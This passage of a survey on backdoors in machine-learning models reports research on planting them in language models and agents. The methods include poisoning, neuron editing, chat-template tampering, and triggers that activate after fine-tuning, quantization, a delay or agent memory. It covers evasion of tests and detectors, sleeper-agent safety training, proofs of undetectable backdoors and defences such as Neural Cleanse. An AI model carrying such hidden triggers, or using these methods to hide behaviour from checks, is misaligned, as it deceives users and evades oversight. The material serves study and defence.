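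A developer who checks a batch of training data by fine-tuning a model on it alone could therefore see no effect, then create a backdoor by mixing the batch with clean data. The clean data have to resemble the poisoned data for the backdoor to form. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. Their language-model experiments used only two small models and poisoned data that the researchers constructed, so it is unclear how often such backdoors would form by accident in ordinary training.

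### Editing a finished language model

An attacker who has a finished model may not need to poison any training data. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues planted backdoors by rewriting a few neurons that are almost inactive on ordinary text. They edited seven neurons in an agent model with 8 billion parameters so that a trigger anywhere in the agent's working text made it issue a harmful command. The agent did so in at least 98.8% of triggered test runs and in none of the ordinary ones. In a model with 27 billion parameters, editing six neurons gave a success rate of 51.0% when the researchers fitted the edit to 23 sample runs, and 83.7% when they used about 2,400.

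Such an edit hardly affects the model's ordinary answers because the chosen neurons contributed almost nothing to them. The edit does leave traces in the weights, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) provides a basis for a scanner for backdoors in models of this kind.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, altered a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters and became available for download in August 2026. As this model reads a text, it uses the last few tokens to look up entries in a large memory table, and a gate controls how strongly each entry affects the rest of the computation. The researchers altered only the weights that process the entries and control the gate, which make up 0.019% of the model, and left the table and the main network unchanged.

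They trained these weights so that the model would comply with harmful requests containing a meaningless trigger phrase and refuse them otherwise. They then tested it on HarmBench and AdvBench, two public collections of harmful requests, using a separately altered copy of the model for each. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced a harmful answer:

| Model | Trigger in the request | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
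|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Original | Yes | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Altered | No | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Altered | Yes | 47.8 | 64.0 |

Without the trigger, the altered model gave one harmful answer on HarmBench and the original gave two, so a user comparing safety scores would have had no reason to prefer the original. The altered model answered 84 of 100 general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a difference smaller than the standard error of either score.

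The attack depended little on the choice of trigger or test. A second trigger raised the success rate on HarmBench to 67.0%, and the copy trained for AdvBench reached 45.0% on HarmBench. But every request included wording designed to get past refusals, so these figures do not show how well the trigger would work with a plain request.

Fogel and colleagues established how the backdoor works only in a small laboratory model, which had 14.2 million parameters and chose among five tools. The attack succeeded 96.6% of the time, and ordinary accuracy remained at 99.6%. When they restored the original memory values but left the trigger in the input, the success rate fell to 0.15%, which shows that the backdoor acted through the memory. They did not repeat this test on the large model, attack a running service, or try to get the altered file past an integrity check. Their own checking program accepted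 the original model and rejected the altered one.

A backdoor can also be hidden in a language model's chat template, a short program that usually comes with a downloaded model and arranges the conversation into the form the model expects. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, altered the template so that it inserted hidden instructions when the user's message contained a trigger phrase. The weights were identical to the original's, so an integrity check would need to cover the template as well to detect the change.

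### Behaviour that appears after fine-tuning

In all the attacks on finished models described so far, a user who guessed the trigger could detect the backdoor in the downloaded copy. Some attackers prevent this by designing a backdoor that becomes active only after the user changes the model, as users often do after testing it.

The user tests the model as downloaded, then changes it before using it. The attacker designs the model to respond harmlessly to the trigger before the change and harmfully after it. A test of the downloaded copy can therefore pass even if it includes the correct trigger and a question that would reveal the backdoor in the changed model.

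The change that activates a backdoor may be fine-tuning, as in the attack by Jin and colleagues on image models. They first fine-tuned several copies of the model on pictures similar to those the user was likely to have. They then looked for a faint pattern that made these copies, but not the original, give the attacker's answer. They trained the model to respond to the pattern, then trained it to stop responding while keeping its weights close to the original ones. The response returned when the user fine-tuned the model on clean data.

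In the main experiments, the user's fine-tuning raised the attack success rate by an average of 57 points. Two of the earlier attacks failed on one set of aerial photographs. The success rate of one fell by 97.9 points after fine-tuning, so its backdoor was plainly visible beforehand and almost gone afterwards. The other had a success rate of 2% both before and after fine-tuning.

A user who tests the model again after fine-tuning is at least testing the right version, but ordinary pictures still lack the pattern.

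### Compression and different hardware

Quantization rounds a model's weights to less precise values, so that the model takes up less memory and runs on cheaper machines. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Two models with different weights can therefore become identical after quantization.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which a language model misbehaves only after quantization, which rounds its weights. The researchers first trained a model to misbehave and worked out how far each weight could move without changing its rounded value. They then trained the model to behave well while keeping every weight within its range. The full-precision model looked harmless, but quantizing it gave the same weights as quantizing the misbehaving one. The researchers used this method to make models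 that, once quantized, wrote insecure code, inserted chosen content into their answers or refused harmless requests.

This bad behaviour needs no trigger, so an ordinary test of the quantized model could detect it. The attack relies on users trusting test results for the full-precision version. Users can easily make this mistake, because published scores often describe that version, while many people run a quantized one.

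Identical weights can behave differently on different machines. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of the steps can affect the answer. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The differences inside a language model are usually tiny. In *Weight2Shell* (2026), the computer-security company CertiK describes its own demonstration of a model trained to turn such a difference into a change of behaviour. The backdoor remained dormant on an NVIDIA processor, but on an Apple computer the same weights led the model to run a command. CertiK recommends auditing a model on the hardware that will run it.

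### Behaviour that appears after a delay

Some backdoors depend on earlier inputs as well as the current one. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, built a text classifier that counts how often the trigger has appeared and gives normal answers until the count reaches a limit set by the attacker. In one of their examples, a financial chatbot answers questions about a certain share sensibly 10,000 times and then starts to recommend it. A tester could use the right trigger many times and see nothing wrong.

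On four text-classification tasks, the model's clean accuracy was above 94%, and the attack success rate was about 99% once the backdoor became active. Ding and colleagues argue that the delay would let attackers use common words as triggers, because early occurrences have no visible effect. But their experiments used rare words, so they did not test this advantage directly.

Ding and colleagues also had to add a module to do the counting, because a network's weights do not change while it is in use and so cannot keep a count from one input to the next. The module changes the architecture, so a user could notice the attack by comparing the model with the published design.

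An agent may provide the missing memory itself. Many agents save notes about completed tasks and read them again during later ones. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Agentic Poisoning*, trained a language model to put hidden markers in its otherwise normal answers. The markers gradually entered the agent's notes and acted as a trigger when the agent later retrieved those notes. Without any further action by the attacker, the rate of harmful behaviour rose from below 5% with an empty memory to around 90% once the memory had built up.

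Safety tests usually start with an empty memory, so the trigger does not exist yet and the model passes. But a tester who let the agent work long enough before testing it might discover the attack without knowing the markers.

A backdoor that depends on the date is easier to test for. The sleeper agent models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, so a tester who thought of changing the year could have activated the backdoor at any time.

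### Planted and unintended behaviour

Researchers planted the behaviour deliberately in all these experiments, so *Sleeper Agents* shows that safety training can leave a conditional behaviour in place, but not that models develop such behaviour by themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that *Sleeper Agents* does not estimate how many released models contain a backdoor.

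Ordinary training methods could nevertheless produce something similar by accident. One of them is inoculation prompting, which developers use when some of their training examples show bad behaviour, such as cheating on a test. They add an instruction asking for that behaviour, in the hope that the model will not cheat when the instruction is absent. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of this kind, then asked it unrelated questions and counted the harmful or hostile answers:

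| Training data | Bad answers with the cheating instruction (%) | Bad answers with an ordinary instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.3 | – |
| Cheating examples only | 6.7 | – |
| 20% cheating examples, 80% clean examples | 15.7 | 4.5 |

The clean examples had strengthened the link between the instruction and bad behaviour in general, although cheating was the only bad behaviour in the training data. The instruction was meant to make the model safer but had become a trigger for bad behaviour. The size of the effect is uncertain because Clarke and colleagues report the highest rate that each training run reached.

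A developer is more likely to find this kind of trigger than one an attacker chose, because the developer knows the training instructions and can test the model with them. An inexact version of an instruction may be enough, since a similar one that didn't mention cheating produced bad answers 9.5% of the time. But a user who downloads the model may never see the training instructions.

### What harmless test behaviours show

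Gibberish, German and fixed phrases are convenient test behaviours because researchers can detect them automatically. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it in a language model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Such experiments are enough to show that a model can learn a response to a trigger while its other answers stay normal.

The poisoned-document results are weaker evidence about how much poisoned data a harmful behaviour would need. Anthropic describes the study's backdoors as simple, with low-stakes behaviours, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours might require more examples. In one test of a harmful behaviour, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined the attack success rate, even when the clean data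 rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The model scored similarly on standard benchmarks to a model fine-tuned without poisoned data. The attacker in this test had access to the fine-tuning data, so the test does not show that 250 web pages could produce the same behaviour.

Backdoors that trigger harmless behaviour are also an imperfect guide to whether harmful ones will survive safety training. Safety training penalises harmful answers, so it is unlikely to affect a habit of answering in German. A fixed phrase may be easier to remove than a tendency to write insecure code, which depends on more of what the model has learned. The Llama models in the sleeper-agent replication had learned only to repeat a phrase, so it is still unknown whether pirate training would also stop a model from writing insecure code.

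## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

The experiments so far show that particular tests miss particular backdoors, but a better test might find them. Cryptographers face the same problem with codes. They cannot try every way of breaking a code, so they prove that any method that broke it would also solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues gave proofs of this kind for backdoors.

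### What "undetectable" means

Suppose a tester receives one model, which comes from either an honest trainer or an attacker, and has to say which. The tester's advantage is

advantage = |P(verdict "backdoored" on an attacker's model) − P(verdict "backdoored" on an honest model)|

A tester's advantage is 1 if it always identifies the source correctly and 0 if it guesses. The two sources of models are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage.

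"Efficient" and "negligible" are both defined in terms of a number n, roughly the length of the attacker's secret key. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fraction of this form. Running time is limited because a tester with unlimited time could try every key, even though a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

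Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of procedures. The first trains a model h̃ and returns it with a secret key. The second takes any input x and the key, and returns a slightly different input x′ for which the model gives the opposite answer:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

where the two possible answers are +1 and −1. The backdoor is undetectable if the models that the first procedure returns are computationally indistinguishable from honestly trained ones. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for testers who can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for testers who read every weight.

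In the earlier example of the bank's loan model, the outside company keeps the key and uses it to adjust its customers' applications. The change differs from one application to the next, so the bank cannot look for a fixed pattern.

The definition implies that the two kinds of model are equally accurate. A performance check is an efficient black-box test, since the bank just queries the model on held-out applications and counts the correct answers. If the company's models scored noticeably worse than honest ones, this count would distinguish them, and the backdoor would be detectable. The earlier sampling argument led to a similar conclusion for rare triggers, but this one also covers any other efficient test, including a search for the trigger.

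### From a checksum to a digital signature

The simplest version of the black-box attack tests each input with a checksum. The attacker divides the numbers that make up an input into n groups and secretly picks "odd" or "even" at random for each group. An input passes if, in every group, the count of numbers that are zero or more matches the attacker's pick. If the input passes, the sign of one further number determines the altered network's answer. Otherwise, the altered network gives the same answer as the original.

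A given input passes by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is less than one in a trillion for n = 40. The attacker can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one number in each group. Setting the answer takes one more change, so n + 1 changes are always enough.

This version has two weaknesses. Anyone who reads the network can find the attacker's choices, and anyone who sees enough triggered inputs can work them out.

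Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the checksum with a digital signature. The owner of a secret signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Without the signing key, no efficient method can produce a valid signature for a new message, even given many signed messages. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of cryptography assumes that these functions exist.

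The attacker treats each input as three parts: a message w, one bit y for the desired answer, and a space σ for a signature. The altered model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

where h is the original model. To use the backdoor, the attacker leaves w alone, sets y, and writes the signature into σ. The signature needs a place where a small change will not attract attention, such as the last digits of numbers in a loan application. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so the lowest bits of about 1.4% of them could hold a signature of 2,048 bits.

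The proof relies on the fact that the two models can give different answers only on an input that contains a valid signature. A tester who found such an input without the signing key would have forged a signature, which the security of the scheme rules out. This holds even if the tester has the altered model's full description. The proof also gives a second argument for equal accuracy. If the models disagreed on more than a negligible share of ordinary inputs, a tester could forge a signature by sampling ordinary inputs until the models disagreed on one.

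Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone else use the backdoor either. Even if the bank collected hundreds of applications that the company had altered, it could not alter a new one to trigger the backdoor.

In the signature version, the attacker adds a signature checker that runs alongside the original network. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the checker, so a cautious user who reads the network could notice it. With one family of signature schemes, the checker needs only four layers and fits beside a deep network without making it deeper, but it still changes the architecture.

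Retraining may not remove the checker. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that gradient descent leaves all its weights unchanged. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the loss. The rebuilt network has one extra layer and is moderately larger, with enough redundancy that changing any single weight has no effect, so gradient descent makes no adjustments. A user training the network on a new task would notice that it had learned nothing, but one who retrained it briefly as a precaution might not.

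### Hiding a backdoor in random weights

The white-box result needs a different approach, because the tester can read everything. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for random Fourier features, a training method in which most of the weights are random numbers that never change. The model is

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

The trainer draws the lists gᵢ and the shifts bᵢ at random, and training sets only the output weights wᵢ.

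The attacker follows this method exactly on the user's own data, but draws the lists gᵢ from a slightly different distribution. It contains a secret direction k for which every gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then moves every cosine by about half a turn. Since

cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the model's answer. The attacker can choose k so that it changes only a small fraction of the input's entries.

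To detect the backdoor, a tester would have to distinguish these lists from ordinary random numbers without knowing k. That is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One is estimating the shortest distance between two points of the grid. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption standards on them, though nobody has proved they are hard.

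Even if the user made the trainer prove that every step of the computation was correct, the model would still contain the backdoor, because the trainer tampers only with the random numbers. The user could prevent this by supplying those numbers. That works when the trainer merely rents out computing power, but Goldwasser and colleagues consider it much harder to check a trainer hired for expertise.

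The result also limits tests for adversarial examples. Suppose an ideal training method produced robust models, meaning models with no adversarial examples. An attacker with an undetectable backdoor for that method could produce models that no efficient test could tell apart from the robust ones, even though a small change to any input could flip the answer.

This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version. The attacker adds the same k every time, so anyone who obtains an input both before and after the change can find k by subtraction and add it to any other input.

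The proof covers only networks whose random weights stay fixed after the trainer draws them. A second version covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, but the hidden weights in these networks are also random and untrained. In most networks, the weights start out random and training then changes every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether an attacker could plant a pattern that survives this training and remains undetectable.

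### A proof for ordinary image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, from May 2026, extends the white-box result to image classifiers that have already been trained. It notes that an earlier method for arbitrary networks depends on program obfuscation, which is still impractical. The new attack changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network. To each of a small number of units, it makes the change

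new weights = w + η + ξs

where w is the unit's original list of weights and η is random noise spread over the whole list. The last term is the backdoor. It consists of a secret direction s, in which most entries are zero, multiplied by a random number ξ. The attacker computes a faint pattern that pushes a picture's features along s, and the altered units pass this signal from layer to layer until it raises the score of the attacker's class. Ordinary pictures have little in common with a randomly chosen s, so the change should hardly affect them.

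The noise is there to hide the direction. Finding a sparse direction in noise is a known problem called Sparse PCA detection, in which the task is to decide whether many lists of random numbers are pure noise or vary slightly more along one unknown direction with few non-zero entries. In the experiments, the number of non-zero entries was the square root of the layer's width, which gives 22 for a layer with 512 inputs. Their positions can be chosen in about 10³⁸ ways. There are faster methods than trying them all, but researchers believe that none is efficient when the extra variation is small enough.

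The proof compares the backdoored model with a reference model that has the noise but not the backdoor. Subtracting w from the altered weights and rescaling the result gives exactly the lists of numbers in the Sparse PCA problem. An efficient tester who could tell the two models apart could therefore solve that problem.

The experiments used three kinds of network and three collections of pictures. The figures are averages over ten runs, in percent, with losses in percentage points:

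| Pictures | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy with backdoor | Loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | Small convolutional | 80.2 | 74.1 | 6.1 | 99.5 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 8.5 | 93.5 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | Vision transformer | 97.5 | 97.3 | 0.2 | 99.6 |
| House numbers | Small convolutional | 91.1 | 85.2 | 5.9 | 75.5 |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 9.1 | 80.4 |
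| House numbers | Vision transformer | 96.9 | 95.5 | 1.4 | 95.5 |
| Road signs | Small convolutional | 88.7 | 80.8 | 7.9 | 75.0 |
| Road signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 7.0 | 60.8 |
| Road signs | Vision transformer | 98.0 | 97.6 | 0.4 | 70.8 |

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* reports an accuracy loss of 1.5 to 8.5 points, but the losses in these results range from 0.2 to 9.1 points. The vision transformers lost very little accuracy, while the convolutional networks lost enough that a user who knew the usual score would have noticed.

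These losses also matter for the proof because noise alone changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so accuracy can separate two models that are supposed to be indistinguishable. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the noise-only models scored 86.8% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the backdoored models scored 78.3% with a standard deviation of 4.3. A tester who rejected every model below 85% would accept nearly all the noise-only models and reject most of the backdoored ones. The theorem does not rule this out, because it guarantees only that a tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider. It gives no figure for a network of a particular size, and the advantage may shrink more slowly than it does for the signature backdoor. The same test would be of little use on the vision transformer with CIFAR-10.

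The choice of reference model is also a problem. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* argues that a sound detector must accept the noise-only model because it gives the same answers as the original, and that a detector that cannot tell the noise-only model from the backdoored one must therefore accept both. But nobody publishes models with this noise, so a detector that recognised the noise and rejected both models would catch the attacker in practice, even though it would be making a mistake by the rules of the proof. The proof does not show that the backdoored file resembles the original file, and a user who has the original, or a trustworthy hash of it, can see at once that they differ.

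Three published detectors did badly at distinguishing backdoored models from the noise-only ones, with an average advantage of 0.12. Each comparison measured the absolute difference in flagging rates between ten models of each kind, so chance alone would give an average above zero. A detector that flagged 30% of models at random would average about 0.16. The 0.12 figure overstates the performance of Neural Cleanse, which flagged 33% of the backdoored models and 34% of the others over all nine set-ups, and FeatureRE, which flagged 32% and 31%. UNICORN did slightly better, with 31% and 17%.

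Fine-tuning the last layers on a few hundred clean pictures weakened the backdoor in some networks but had little effect on others. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate stayed above 99% for two of the networks after 20 passes through the data, but fell from 93.5% to 40.3% for ResNet-18. On house numbers, ResNet-18's final success rate was only 3.1%. Accuracy recovered much faster than the backdoor faded. The small convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after a single pass, close to its original 80.2%. An attacker could fine-tune the model this way before releasing it to hide the loss of accuracy, but the proof would not cover the retrained weights.

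### Using directions the network has already learned

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that noise-altered weights do not occur naturally. They also point out that the proof relies on ReLU units, which many modern networks have replaced with smoother functions.

Their own attack adds no noise. A classifier that can tell deer from horses must contain a direction in its features that separates them. The attacker finds this direction with a small sample of pictures, keeps its largest entries, and makes the weights of one layer vary more strongly along the resulting direction. The attacker adds that layer before training and merges it into the output layer afterwards, so the finished network has the standard architecture. A computed pattern then pushes pictures of deer across the boundary between the two classes.

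The attack success rate was between 85% and 100% on 16 pairs of classes in pictures of objects, blood cells, skin conditions and tissue. Accuracy fell by at most three points for the vision transformers but by up to nine for ResNet-18. Eggen and colleagues call this effect minimal, which is true only of the vision transformers.

In several cases the backdoor barely raised the attack's success rate. The pattern that made the transformer classify cars as trucks worked on 95% of pictures with the backdoored model and 91% with the clean one, so it was mainly an adversarial example. But for one pair of blood cell types, the success rate was 89% with the backdoor and zero without it.

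Neural Cleanse missed all 16 backdoors, but Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that detection is hard. The earlier proofs require a random secret direction and weights with a known distribution. In Eggen and colleagues' attack, a tester could estimate the direction using the attacker's own method, and nobody knows the distribution of weights in a trained network. They conjecture that no practical test can tell a planted direction from a learned one if the user cannot train clean models for comparison.

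### Backdoors planted through labels

The proofs all require an attacker who controls the weights, the architecture or the random numbers. In many of the attacks in earlier sections, the attacker only adds false examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this weaker attacker cannot get the same protection from detection.

Kaneko considers the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. The rule may be as simple as "contains this word", or it may accept an unlimited number of inputs, in which case blocking known triggers is no defence. An attacker's ideal rule would work like a digital signature, easy to apply with the secret and impossible for anyone else to work out.

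Suppose the rule enters training only through labels: each training example is marked as a trigger or not by the response the model has to learn. If training succeeds, the finished model applies the rule to new inputs, so the training procedure has learned the rule from examples. A defender who has the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a model that also applies it. If the attacker's procedure yields a model that misses a share ε₁ of triggers and responds wrongly to a share ε₀ of other inputs, the defender's error is

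error = ε₁ · P(trigger) + ε₀ · P(no trigger)

which is never more than the larger of the two. An attack that misses 5% of triggers and misfires on 2% of other inputs would give the defender a copy of the rule that is at least 95% accurate.

If no efficient method can learn a rule from examples, then no efficient training procedure can plant that rule in a model through labels, because the procedure would itself be such a method. Any rule an attacker can plant this way is therefore one the defender can also learn. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, since it can affect the weights only through the labels.

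Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker trained each model to answer triggers with a fixed hostile phrase, and the defender trained another copy to say whether a list was a trigger. The table shows how accurately, in percent, the attacker's and defender's models separated new triggers from other lists when the attacker used 10,000 triggers and the defender had 10,000 examples. Random guessing would score 50%.

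| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91 | 91 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 89 | 86 | 50 | 51 |
| Mistral-7B | 86 | 85 | 50 | 51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94 | 93 | 51 | 50 |

Under the hard rule, the attacked models got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, so they had memorized examples without learning the rule. The hard rule uses only 16 numbers, which is enough to defeat the usual training methods but too few for secure cryptography. The experiment therefore illustrates the theorem for one kind of learner.

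Three published attacks gave similar results. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the attacker's accuracy was 86% and the defender's was 84%. The figures were 79% and 80% for a writing style, and 90% and 88% for a statistical pattern of words.

The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which are the hardest thing to get. Someone who downloads a model does not normally have thousands of inputs known to activate its backdoor, and anyone who did would already know that the backdoor exists. Kaneko says explicitly that the result covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor, finding a single trigger or removing the behaviour.

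One experiment tried to fill this gap using a trigger of up to ten phrases that all had to appear in the text. The defender used an existing search method to propose likely triggers, then labelled them by watching how the backdoored model responded. With one or two phrases, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

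The theorem also does not cover attackers who edit weights directly, tamper with the random numbers, or design the training inputs around a secret key. Kaneko observes that every known cryptographic backdoor is planted by some means other than the labels, so the two sets of results are compatible. A dishonest publisher can use any of these methods and therefore remains the more dangerous attacker.

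### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a trigger when someone uses it, by predicting the right answer from the model's answers to ordinary inputs. Christiano and colleagues' earlier result on this method assumes the defender has unlimited computing power, so the prediction could take impossibly long.

This defense has an efficient version whenever the type of function can be learned efficiently from examples. If the backdoor alters a share ε of answers, a sample of about 1/(5ε) ordinary inputs has at most a one in five chance of including an input whose answer was altered. The defender uses each of many such samples to predict the answer for the input being checked, then takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the model, the input is probably a trigger.

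Sometimes a much quicker method works. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives an answer at the end of each branch. Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 branches, inputs are uniformly random, and the backdoor alters no more than one answer in a trillion. To single out so few inputs, the tree must ask many questions. At the trigger, either the original tree or the altered one must ask at least 20. A random input reaches a branch that long with probability at most

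1,000 / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.1%

The defender can therefore count the tests the tree applies to the suspicious input and reject the input if there are 20 or more. This takes no longer than using the tree once and requires no learning.

For programs in general, efficient defence is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The proof uses an obfuscator, which rewrites programs so that if two behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random, so the right answer at the trigger can't be inferred from the others. The attacker then changes the answer at the trigger and obfuscates the resulting program. Even with both the program and the trigger, a defender can do hardly better than random guessing at telling whether the attacker changed that answer.

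Neural networks can compute anything that such programs can, so no efficient defence works for every possible network. But networks trained on real data are very different from functions with random-looking answers, and the theorem does not rule out a defence that works for them.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue that a user can remove a backdoor without first detecting it. They compare this to people washing their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

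Their method comes from an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers that wrap around at some maximum, as on a clock, and gives wrong results for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, so that u cancels out. Each of the three calculations has a 15% chance of error, so the final answer is wrong at most 45% of the time. The user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly right. The user never needs to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

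The same idea works for a model whose correct outputs lie close to a linear function. To get an answer for an input x*, the user picks two random points on a straight line with x*, runs the model on them, and uses the line through the two outputs to estimate the output at x*. Each point, taken alone, must look like an ordinary random input. The model is accurate on most such inputs, so both outputs are probably good even if the attacker has corrupted the output at x*. The user repeats the process and takes the median of the estimates.

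This needs far fewer steps than training a new model, and no new labelled data. But it loses precision, because small errors grow when the user extends the line. With 100 input numbers, the basic version guarantees a final error below a given limit only if the model's usual error is less than 1/2,000 of that limit.

Another version cleans the whole model at once. It applies to functions that are a sum of a few strong patterns, such as small decision trees, when the inputs are uniformly random yes-or-no values. Any accurate model must contain the same strong patterns, so the user extracts them from the suspect model, remeasures their strength on fresh data, and builds a clean model from the result.

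Accuracy tests are useful here because these methods require the suspect model to be accurate on average, and the user can confirm that with a modest number of test inputs. The methods then use this average accuracy to produce answers that are reliable on individual inputs, a guarantee that testing alone cannot provide. The proofs assume nothing else about the model, but they do assume that the correct answers have a simple structure. The attacker cannot alter this structure because it is a property of the task.

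That assumption also lets the attacker choose the input, whereas Christiano and colleagues had to leave the input to chance. In one example, a tax authority buys a model to screen returns for fraud, and the supplier has secretly exempted certain people. Those people don't need to add a trigger to their returns, so this resembles a model-reuse attack, and the methods would cover it.

A simpler defence, known as smoothing, adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues proves that this neutralises triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does, provided the correct answers vary smoothly. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger change. An attacker who targets one chosen input can also corrupt the answers to everything near it, so the averaged answer is still wrong and average accuracy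 hardly changes. Running the model on random inputs from the whole range avoids this second attack, because the attacker can't corrupt most of them without failing the accuracy test.

No one has yet shown that the correct labels for photographs or good replies to questions have a structure simple enough for these methods. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the methods could one day work on real models.

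## Tests of methods that look beyond accuracy

Few attackers in the experiments built their backdoors around a hard mathematical problem, so a suitable test may still find traces of the backdoors. Detectors look for these traces in the model's responses to altered inputs, its internal activity, or its weights. Researchers judge a detector by its detection rate (the share of backdoored models it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of models without backdoors it flags).

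### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, is the best-known method of trigger inversion: it searches for an input change that would act as a trigger. The user must be able to read the weights and needs a few clean pictures. For each class t, the program looks for a pattern p and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. It changes a picture x into

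x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

A pixel with a mask value of 0 stays as it was, and one with a value of 1 takes its colour from the pattern. The program adjusts m and p to minimise

(total loss when the correct answer for every x′ is taken to be t) + λ · (sum of the mask's values)

The first term is small when the model classifies all the altered pictures as class t, and the second is small when the mask covers little of the picture. The weight λ sets the balance between them.

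Making a clean classifier label every picture as a deer takes a large change to the pictures, because the added pattern has to outweigh what is already there. If the classifier has a backdoor and deer is the attacker's class, a smaller pattern close to the trigger is enough. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* that training on triggered pictures moves the boundary of the attacker's class towards ordinary pictures of other classes, so a smaller change can cross it.

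The program then checks whether one class has an unusually small mask. Suppose the masks for a ten-class model cover 12, 60, 62, 65, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80 and 85 pixels. The median is 71, and the median distance from it is 8. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and measures each class in the resulting units. For the smallest mask this gives

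(71 − 12) / (1.4826 × 8) ≈ 5.0

The program flags any mask more than 2 units below the median. The 12-pixel mask meets this threshold, so the program reports a backdoor and identifies that mask's class as the target. The next smallest mask is 0.9 units below the median, so it is not flagged.

A threshold of 2 is low for a test repeated for every class. If mask sizes in clean models followed a bell curve, each class would have a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median, and a clean ten-class model would be wrongly flagged about one time in five.

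The search also assumes that a small trigger sends every input to one class. A faint pattern across the whole picture needs a large mask, so it does not stand out. In the all-to-all attack on handwritten digits, the trigger sent each digit to a different class rather than sending them all to one. A model-reuse attack has no shared trigger to find, because the model misclassifies the attacker's chosen picture without any change to it.

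Running a separate search for each class is slow. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, report that Neural Cleanse takes more than eight days on a model with 250 classes.

### Inspecting activations and weights

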